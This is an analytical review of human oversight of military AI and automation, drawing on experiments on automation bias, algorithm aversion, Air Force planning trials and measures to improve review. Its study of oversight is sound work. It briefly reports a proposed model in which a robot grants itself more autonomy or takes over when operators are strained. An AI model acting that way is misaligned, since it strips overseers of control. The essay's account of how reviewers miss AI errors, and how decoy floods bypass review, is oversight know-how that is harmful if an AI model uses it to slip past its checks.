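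A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came straight after one in which the checks had failed, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups are small, and programming differs from guarding a depot, but the result fits well with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

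### Lost skill and too little time

An operator who has only watched a machine may be unable to take over from it. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator who spends months monitoring may lose that expertise. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than average. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

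An army could repeat this pattern. Its first reviewers may have spent years identifying aircraft by eye, while their successors may have seen few unlabelled pictures. In the earlier table's terms, the successors would have lower sensitivity, and telling them to be more sceptical would only make them reject more true alarms. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

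Even a skilled person needs time to understand a situation. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information to go on. The depot operator has 40 seconds, and if she was watching another screen when the alarm sounded, she must spend part of that time working out what else is in the air. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

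She also called monitoring a computer's decisions an "impossible task" in some cases. If a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This argument is strong for a system that ranks hundreds of possible targets in a minute. It is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a route that must avoid a forbidden zone, or when the person has information the computer lacks.

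### Human approval in name only

If these conditions are bad enough, approval becomes a formality. In an opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, who ran the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators pressed P to proceed dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and gave the patient repeated overdoses. The machine's software flaws led to six overdose accidents, three of them fatal.

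Dickerson calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure", and considers the illusion of oversight worse than having none. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong, because even the deferential reviewer stops 59 of 198 false alarms. But it becomes true if the army relaxes other safeguards because a person is there. If the army accepted a cheaper classifier that falsely flags 4% of harmless objects instead of 2%, there would be 396 false alarms. The reviewer would let 277 of them through, more than the 198 that the better classifier would produce with no reviewer.

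In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accuse writers and companies of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe without explaining what the person does. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when the AI outperformed the person, and better when it did not.

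Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems, because a control loop sends commands back to a machine, whereas being "in the loop" among coworkers only means being informed. The criticism applies well to an analyst who initials a list of targets. The depot's turret does have a control loop, since the operator's approval makes it fire, but describing her as "in the loop" still leaves open whether she knows enough to refuse.

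### The case for keeping a person

The best argument for the check is that people have abilities that the reviewer's error rates don't measure. They notice context that is missing from the data, as when the operator remembers a telephone call about a blood delivery. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) records the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases and bringing in ethical considerations, and cites studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and treats the variability of human behaviour, which engineers often try to suppress, as an asset without which procedures and automation would not work. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators have to fill the gaps because written procedures can't cover every event, and that they can be impressive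 problem solvers when they are not under time pressure.

A person can also refuse an unlawful order. If a commander tells the depot to fire on people who are surrendering, software will carry out the order if its settings permit it, while a soldier can recognise the order as criminal and decline. This protection is uncertain, because soldiers have obeyed such orders, but it is lost entirely if no soldier is involved.

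Finally, a person can stop a repeated error. A classifier that mistakes one kind of kite for a drone will keep making that mistake at every post until somebody changes it. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing the mistake at each alarm. The chance that she notices at least once in five alarms is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. On average, she would wrongly approve two or three shots first. Even a weak check can limit a recurring error if one discovery prevents all later cases. But if she misses the mistake for the same reason each time, she may never discover it.

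*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign. An operator can refuse a shot at a kite, but to stop the error from recurring, somebody else has to collect such refusals from all the posts and have the authority to withdraw the classifier. The Therac-25 machines stayed in use even though operators saw the error messages hundreds of times.

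According to Sterz and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. At the depot, she has that power only if the stop button works and her commander will respect a refusal. To know enough about the situation, she needs a source other than the classifier and time to consult it. Self-control requires rest and a workload that lets her concentrate. If the unit rewarded fast approvals, that could weaken her intention to reduce the risk.

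The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) applies a similar standard, counting oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Sterz and colleagues add that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. An operator without them may still be blamed for a wrongful shot. Douer and Meyer describe people in that position as "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

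## Experiments on operators who follow or reject machine advice

The error rates of the depot's reviewers were invented. To measure real ones, experimenters give people a task and a machine's advice, make some of the advice wrong, and record how people respond. The most informative experiments also include a group that does the same task without the machine, because people also make mistakes on their own.

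### Bad advice and missing alarms

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an influential early experiment that compared people working with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while the other half had only the flight instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

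An imperfect aid can lead its user into two kinds of error. She makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation even though the instruments contradict it. She makes an error of omission when she does nothing because the aid failed to report a problem. At the depot, shooting a gull labelled "quadcopter" would be an error of commission, and missing a drone labelled "bird" would be an error of omission.

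The students without the computer did better than those with it. A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid. It attributes the errors of omission to the aid rather than to general carelessness, because people without one did not show the same tendency. But the aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly.

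Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends partly on how often it fails. Suppose operators notice 90% of problems without an aid, 95% when the aid reports them, and 60% when it misses them (all three rates are invented). The aid raises detection by 5 percentage points for problems it reports and lowers it by 30 for those it misses, so it helps overall if it misses fewer than one problem in seven. That standard is easy to meet in peacetime but harder to meet against an enemy who has learned what the aid misses.

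Students in a basic simulator have little training and face no real consequences for mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues instead tested professional pilots used to computerised cockpits, in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this pattern appeared only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

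The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If the depot operator did the same after a wrongful shot, she could sincerely tell investigators that she had seen rotors on a gull. They would need a recording of her screen to find out what she had been looking at.

### Knowledge of AI and the readiness to switch

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their features and practised five times with feedback. They then made ten identifications of partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an AI system or a human analyst offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice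 was right, so it was right about half the time.

Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants' background in AI from 0 to 1 by combining measures of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest score had a 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the highest score. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

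The fall at the top of the index is less certain than the rise. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% figure is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, the same coefficients give about 19%, close to the curve's starting value.

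Switching can also be the right choice. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice identifications right, compared with 2.5 expected from chance. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, and the experimenters had told some of them that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training". A better measure is the share of switches that corrected an error. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore have helped people choose which advice to take, even if it barely changed how much they took.

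More skilled participants also switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice identification right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

### Cadets compared with civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a difference between West Point cadets and young members of the public who had attended university in a task that involved identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who would do this work, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. With Samotin, a West Point researcher, they gave the task to 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 of the university-educated participants from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or younger. They measured errors using only the easier rounds, in which participants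 could check the advice against a printed guide.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians did. After adjustment for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to it, age and sex, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets (uncertainty range 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%), and the ranges do not overlap. The study also reports rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they measure the same kind of error as a share of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong.

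This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets got 77% of the practice identifications right, against 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own judgement. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five answers are a crude measure of skill. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's teaching on AI and decision-making contributed, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

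Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched after 8.5% of opinions from advisers described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% of opinions from advisers still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The exact rates are doubtful, because the article's text and tables give different overall figures for switching. The "tested" advisers in this experiment were wrong just as often as the others, so the pattern is not the sign of well-calibrated trust that Kahn and colleagues take it to be, though it would be in ordinary life. Officers who respond to credentials need accurate ones, and a supplier's exaggerated test results might mislead them more than they would mislead civilians.

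The experiment measured only errors of commission. Cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice an aircraft that the machine had failed to report.

### Reasoning with a chatbot at hand

In the aircraft task, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst who uses a language model may ask it first and never form her own view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme form of this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

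Psychologists often distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning done outside the brain by AI, which can supplement or replace the other two. In three experiments with 1,372 participants, they used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the quick, tempting answer is wrong. In a typical puzzle, a radio and its battery cost $110 together, and the radio costs $100 more than the battery. When asked the battery's price, most people think of $10, but the answer is $5.

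Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that this third system now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That is a broad claim to base on puzzles, each of which has one right answer that a careful person can confirm with a little arithmetic. Nobody can confirm an assessment of an enemy's intentions that way. Accepting answers without checking them could therefore be a worse problem in intelligence work, because a reader who doesn't check a wrong sum is unlikely to check a summary of forty reports.

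Accepting an answer without much thought can also be sensible, as it is for Douer and Meyer's perfectly rational operator when the machine is much better than she is. To tell surrender from sensible delegation, experimenters would need to test whether people check more carefully when errors have worse consequences or the machine has become less reliable.

### Rejecting good advice

Rejecting correct AI advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion, appears to be far more common in the West Point study than following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues classify 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians' as such rejections.

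These figures almost certainly include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so there was no advice to reject. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they seem to have counted nearly all of them. About half of the 516, or 258, would have come with correct advice, and they classified 229 of those as rejections. But cadets who identify 77% of aircraft correctly would already have been right in most of those rounds. The study therefore gives no usable estimate of how often people refused a correction they needed. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

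*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides better evidence. This review found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. To compare different tasks, it expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

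| Combined performance compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

The last row is a sign that people rejected good advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Anyone who always accepted that output would have matched the AI's score, so a person who scored worse must have overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

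Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team's experiments that illustrate the pattern. The two tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Share of correct answers | Fake hotel reviews | Bird pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI advice | 69% | 90% |

A rough calculation suggests that the difference arises when people and the AI disagree. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that people and the AI make errors independently, and that people keep any answer the AI agrees with. On 100 hotel reviews, the two would disagree about 48 times, and the AI would be right in 33 of those cases. To score 69% overall, people must have ended up right in only 29 of the 48, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. On 100 bird pictures, the two would disagree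 36 times, and the person would initially be right in 22 of those cases. To score 90%, people must have ended up right in 31 of the 36, because they knew enough about birds to recognise most of their own mistakes once they saw that the AI disagreed.

Vaccaro and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. An army usually buys a classifier because it outperforms sentries, and judging by the experiments, a sentry's review will then make the result less accurate on average. That loss may be acceptable if the errors she prevents are worse than the ones she adds. An army that cannot lawfully or safely leave the decision to the machine also benefits if the sentry and classifier together do better than people alone.

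The effect of combining people with AI also depended on the task. When people chose between fixed options, the combination performed 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI alone. When they created content such as text or images, it performed 0.19 above, though with only 34 results the true effect could be zero. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and the person then chose between their answers. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, as Fitts had proposed in 1951. Their average gain was 0.22, with an uncertainty range of −0.42 to 0.87, so the classic argument for human-machine teams remains largely untested in this literature.

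The averages hide very large differences between experiments, and the review could not explain most of them. It also excludes tasks that either people or AI cannot do alone. A sentry cannot inspect 10,000 radar tracks in a day on her own, so an experiment on that task would not qualify, although machines may help most with such tasks.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The most favourable military results come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The Air Force held three of them in Las Vegas in 2025. Software developers had about two weeks to build planning tools, which officers and other personnel then tested in simulated battles. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that the tools had sped up decision-making sevenfold without adding errors, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster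 than humans can* (2025).

In the second experiment, six companies and a military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for each target. Published accounts of the tools' speed differ, partly because they measure different things. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate about 400 times as high. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, also citing Claude, compares 10 seconds for one machine plan with 16 minutes for a person, a ratio of 96.

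The more important discrepancy is about quality. The official account puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance", while Claude said that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense reports that the errors he described were subtle, such as choosing an unsuitable sensor for the weather. Both statements could be true if the human plans were equally flawed, but neither includes a score for the human plans. The official account does say that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time and that one adjustment "would have raised" this above 90%, though the higher figure is a prediction.

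Claude concluded that a human must stay in the loop to make sure that all the plans are viable. The number of plans makes that hard. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would contain an error, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours. In practice, a staff would look only at the few that the software ranked highest. If they examined three and each had a 70% chance of being valid, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was valid but only a 34% chance that all three were. The extra options help officers who can spot the flawed ones, which is hardest when the errors are subtle.

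The third experiment, in September 2025, involved American, Canadian and British personnel. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said the tools needed less than a minute and were "up to 90% faster", although cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave nearly two minutes.

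In a follow-up interview in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure. People had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and often forgot or misremembered parts of it. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company that scored 97% had reformatted all the spreadsheets and instructions so that its software could read them. The 48% score is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced staff would do on familiar work.

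The 97% figure also applies only to the best tool. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither account reports how many it judged or whether the judges knew which came from a machine. Weather, which had caused trouble in the second experiment, entered the third only when organisers announced events such as an airfield closure. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out.

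The speed still matters, because a staff that gets a usable draft in one minute instead of 19 has 18 more minutes to improve it. Drafting a plan is also a creative task, and Vaccaro and colleagues found some sign of gains on tasks of that kind. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. But the headline figures compare machine plans with human plans, and don't measure how often officers like her found and fixed the other 20%, or how often they rejected a good plan.

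The Air Force continued the series in mid-2026 with MASH, a larger two-week event. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. At a later event, a Space Force member led a mixed crew while researchers collected data on workload. In Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources.

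### From volunteers to trained crews

Trained crews are not immune to automation bias, since professional pilots showed signs of it in Mosier and colleagues' study. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Soldiers will therefore probably follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, but the laboratory error rates are a much weaker guide to how often they will do so.

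The aircraft experiments gave wrong advice half the time, which no army would accept from a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Cadets who followed 8.3% of wrong advice in a short experiment might follow a far larger share after months with a classifier that was nearly always right. The total harm could still fall, because wrong advice would be rarer. If half the advice is wrong and people follow 8.3% of it, about 4% of decisions go wrong because of the machine. If only 2% of the advice is wrong and people follow half of it, the share is 1%.

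Low stakes are another problem. The cadets' reward for taking part was worth 0.1% of their course marks, and they typically finished in 12 minutes. Horowitz and Kahn mention research suggesting that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, which would make soldiers less likely to follow bad advice and more likely to reject good advice. But an operator who fears that a drone is about to hit her own position has a strong motive to accept an alarm, and by the seventh hour of a shift she may be too tired to question one. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

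Volunteers in these studies also decided alone, whereas soldiers work under orders and procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that a procedure can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who obeys it may approve the wrong target without any personal bias. A survey of individual cadets cannot detect this problem, and better training of individuals would not fix it.

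Experiments on serving crews at their own equipment would give more relevant error rates, but realistic ones take a long time. Researchers need 5,000 decisions to observe 100 responses to wrong advice from a machine that errs once in 50 cases. At 40 seconds each, that is about 56 hours of work. Experimenters usually save time by making errors more common, but frequent errors may make participants more suspicious than a crew whose machine has been right all month.

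## Measures meant to improve human oversight

Designers and commanders can try to help the depot operator catch more of the classifier's mistakes by changing what she sees, when she sees it, how she trains or how much work she has. Simply making her more sceptical would also lead her to reject more correct alarms, so a useful measure has to help her tell correct advice from wrong.

### Matching trust to reliability

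A machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether any single recommendation is right. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used software that judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. It was right on 42 of 50 reviews, or 84%. It was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was highest, but on only 18 of the other 25. Someone who trusted it equally on every review would have trusted it too little on the high-confidence reviews and too much on the others.

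Trust can also be justified for one job but not another. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles but does not account for civilians near them.

In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara (2017) describes trust as calibrated when people rely on a machine when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong. A simple measure is the share of correct advice a person accepts minus the share of wrong advice they accept. Someone who accepts 90% of each scores zero, despite following most of the correct advice.

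Questionnaires about trust can be misleading. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, people rated their trust lowest with the display that led them to accept wrong advice least often.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) is a good example of the measurement. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles while software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Bhaskara reports how often people accepted the software's advice with each of three displays. The figures for the simplest display are calculated from the reported improvements.

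| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

At these rates, participants chose the right plan in about 68% of missions with the simplest display and 86% with the fullest. Neither their workload nor their response time increased. But the reasons and uncertainties on the screen were always accurate. Participants also received separate messages that could reveal a bad plan, whereas the depot operator often has only the picture that the classifier has misread.

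### Showing the machine's confidence

A confidence score can help operators spend their limited time on doubtful cases. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the software's recommendation and its confidence judged 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the software alone. However, no group saw recommendations without confidence scores, so the experiment cannot show how much the scores contributed.

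Mercado and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect better. Adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" cut acceptance of wrong advice from 33% to 19%. But Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found no significant benefit from adding a percentage to an explanation when a simulated AI was unsure. A statement about fog may be more useful than a number because the operator then knows what to check, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

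The main difficulty with a confidence display is keeping it accurate. Bansal and colleagues corrected their software's poorly calibrated scores using labelled reviews from the same source. An army seldom has labelled examples from a new front, and a wrong score may be worse than none. Even when scores are well calibrated, some errors still receive high confidence. One of the software's eight errors was among the 25 reviews with the highest confidence scores, which a busy operator would be least likely to check.

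Soldiers may also dislike the display that helps them perform better, so a unit that chose displays by soldiers' ratings could pick the wrong one. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested another interface for managing uncrewed vehicles. Operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, but this also appeared to make it less usable.

### Explaining recommendations

An explanation is meant to let the operator check the machine's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each group. For the reviews, the software highlighted phrases supporting its answer. The test questions came with short written arguments.

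Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations helped people when the software was right but misled them when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy on the software's mistakes was 5% higher with explanations. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them taught participants to rely on the software less.

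These explanations differed in kind from Mercado and colleagues', which may be why the results seem to conflict with their success. Their operator was told facts she could compare with her orders, such as a vehicle's speed or sensor coverage. The highlighted phrases added no information, because the reader already had the whole review, and they drew her attention to the evidence for one side. If the depot's classifier highlighted a gull's wingtips as rotors, the operator might find the wrong label more convincing.

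Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the best evidence for the software's second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the software less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. The evidence gave them a reason to doubt the recommendation but did not necessarily help them find the right answer.

Adding detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, software recommended route changes for a convoy. People accepted wrong advice less often when the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also said how old that information was, the improvement disappeared. The age of the information is relevant, but it gave participants one more thing to interpret.

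All of these experiments predate today's language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. A wrong explanation from such a model may therefore be more persuasive than a few highlighted words. The 2026 programming experiment described earlier is closer to current practice, and its participants missed most of the hidden defects in an AI agent's work.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

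An operator who forms her own judgement before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two related methods of making people think, which they call cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace. It combines the three forcing designs because they did not differ significantly.

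| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them. Yet overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages, they were correct in an estimated 67% of those cases with forcing and 72% with immediate advice. On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five, though small changes in the averages would move this threshold a long way. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following bad advice is much worse than rejecting good advice.

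Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. Time is a greater problem at the depot, where a 30-second wait would take most of the operator's 40 seconds. But the radar detects the object at 900 metres, about 20 seconds before it comes within firing range. The post could show her the picture immediately and hide the label until she had entered her own answer.

However, if the post shows her only objects that the classifier has flagged, she knows the classifier's answer as soon as a picture appears. To keep the answer hidden, the post would have to mix in pictures of unflagged objects, which would double her work if there were one for every alarm. Deciding first also doesn't remove the problem entirely, since the West Point cadets gave their own answers first and still followed some wrong advice.

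### Training with planted errors

Instructors can insert wrong recommendations into an exercise and tell operators afterwards which ones they missed. This gives operators experience of machine failures that they might otherwise not see for months. The book-review results fit this idea, since people may have learned from the software's obvious mistakes. But in the programming experiment, a visible failure seemed to make people more attentive only briefly, so units would probably have to repeat the training often.

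Planted errors also make operators' performance easier to measure, because instructors don't have to wait through thousands of decisions for a reliable machine to fail. An instructor can plant 100 errors in a little over an hour of 40-second reviews. Smaller exercises give less precise estimates. If an operator catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

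The training can also teach operators the wrong threshold. In the earlier example, the operator faced 198 false alarms and 95 true ones. If instructors add 100 false alarms, the ratio of false to true alarms rises from about 2.1 to 3.1, and an operator who adapts to the exercise will demand too much evidence on duty. To keep the ratio the same, instructors would also need to add about 48 true alarms. Planting errors during live operations is riskier, because an operator may dismiss a real attack as a test.

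The errors planted in a reviewer's training should resemble the ones the reviewer will meet on duty. Instructors can collect the classifier's past mistakes, including those that fooled other reviewers, but they cannot include a deception that the enemy has not yet used.

### Adjusting workload and limiting reviews

Software could estimate an operator's workload from her response times or the number of alarms waiting, and adjust how much work it gives her. Researchers disagree about whether the machine should gain or lose authority when the operator is under strain. Bhaskara describes a model by Lyons in which a robot that detects a tired or distressed person recommends more autonomy for itself, or takes over if human limitations endanger safety. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, instead propose a system that reduces the AI's authority and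 slows the flow of tasks when the person's workload passes a limit.

Applied to a weapon, Lyons's approach would remove human judgement during the heaviest attacks, when mistakes about what is in the air are also likely. Reducing the AI's authority keeps the person in charge but gives her more to do, so it works only if she can delay tasks or hand them to somebody else. She could delay a report on a supply route but not the response to an incoming drone.

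Maathuis and Cools have tested their approach only in a computer simulation, and their workload equation is doubtful. The equation subtracts the share of work done by hand, so doing more by hand would lower the person's workload, but their explanation implies the reverse. Experiments with crews would need to vary the number of alarms and measure how often people accept correct and wrong advice at each level, as well as ask them how busy they felt.

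A fixed limit on how many alarms each person reviews per shift is simpler. At five minutes an alarm, three reviewers working full eight-hour shifts could not quite finish the 293 alarms in the earlier example. If a limit of 72 alarms each leaves them two hours a shift for breaks and other duties, the post needs five reviewers a day. The need for extra reviewers is the most direct drawback of any measure here, and it reduces the saving in soldiers that made the system attractive.

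Daily limits do not solve the problem of sudden attacks. If ten drones come within range together and each leaves 40 seconds for a decision, one careful reviewer has time to judge only one of them. The commander must decide in advance what happens to the other nine. If the turret holds fire, they may destroy the depot. If it fires without review, an enemy can bypass human oversight by sending enough cheap decoys, and any civilian aircraft nearby also loses the protection of review. More reviewers on call would help, but only if they already know what is in the sky.

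### Operators as handlers

The measures described so far help someone who approves or refuses a recommendation at the last moment. Wood would give people a larger role, starting much earlier, by treating them as handlers of AI systems, much as soldiers handle military dogs. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking, but she has watched it train and knows what is likely to distract it. Wood argues that trust in an opaque machine can also come from familiarity, and that explanations of how it works are helpful but not essential.

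Under this proposal, future operators join the classifier's training, study its data and try to trick it. They decide when conditions are suitable for using it and can halt a strike. After a mission, they help technicians investigate errors and have a say in retraining. The depot operator might learn, for example, that the classifier confuses gulls with quadcopters at dusk, and ask for a second sensor at that hour. Wood also holds operators responsible for what their systems do, which is fair only if commanders respect their refusals and give them time to judge.

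Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs in important ways, such as that networked machines can repeat one error across many weapons. Soldiers may also become too attached to machines; one bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As a partial remedy, Wood suggests pairing a handler with a program that engineers can install in replaceable vehicles.

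Each software update can also make a handler's experience outdated. Familiarity could produce misplaced trust. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in the AI followed more of its wrong suggestions. Getting to know one system well takes time, which fits poorly with plans for one soldier to supervise many systems.

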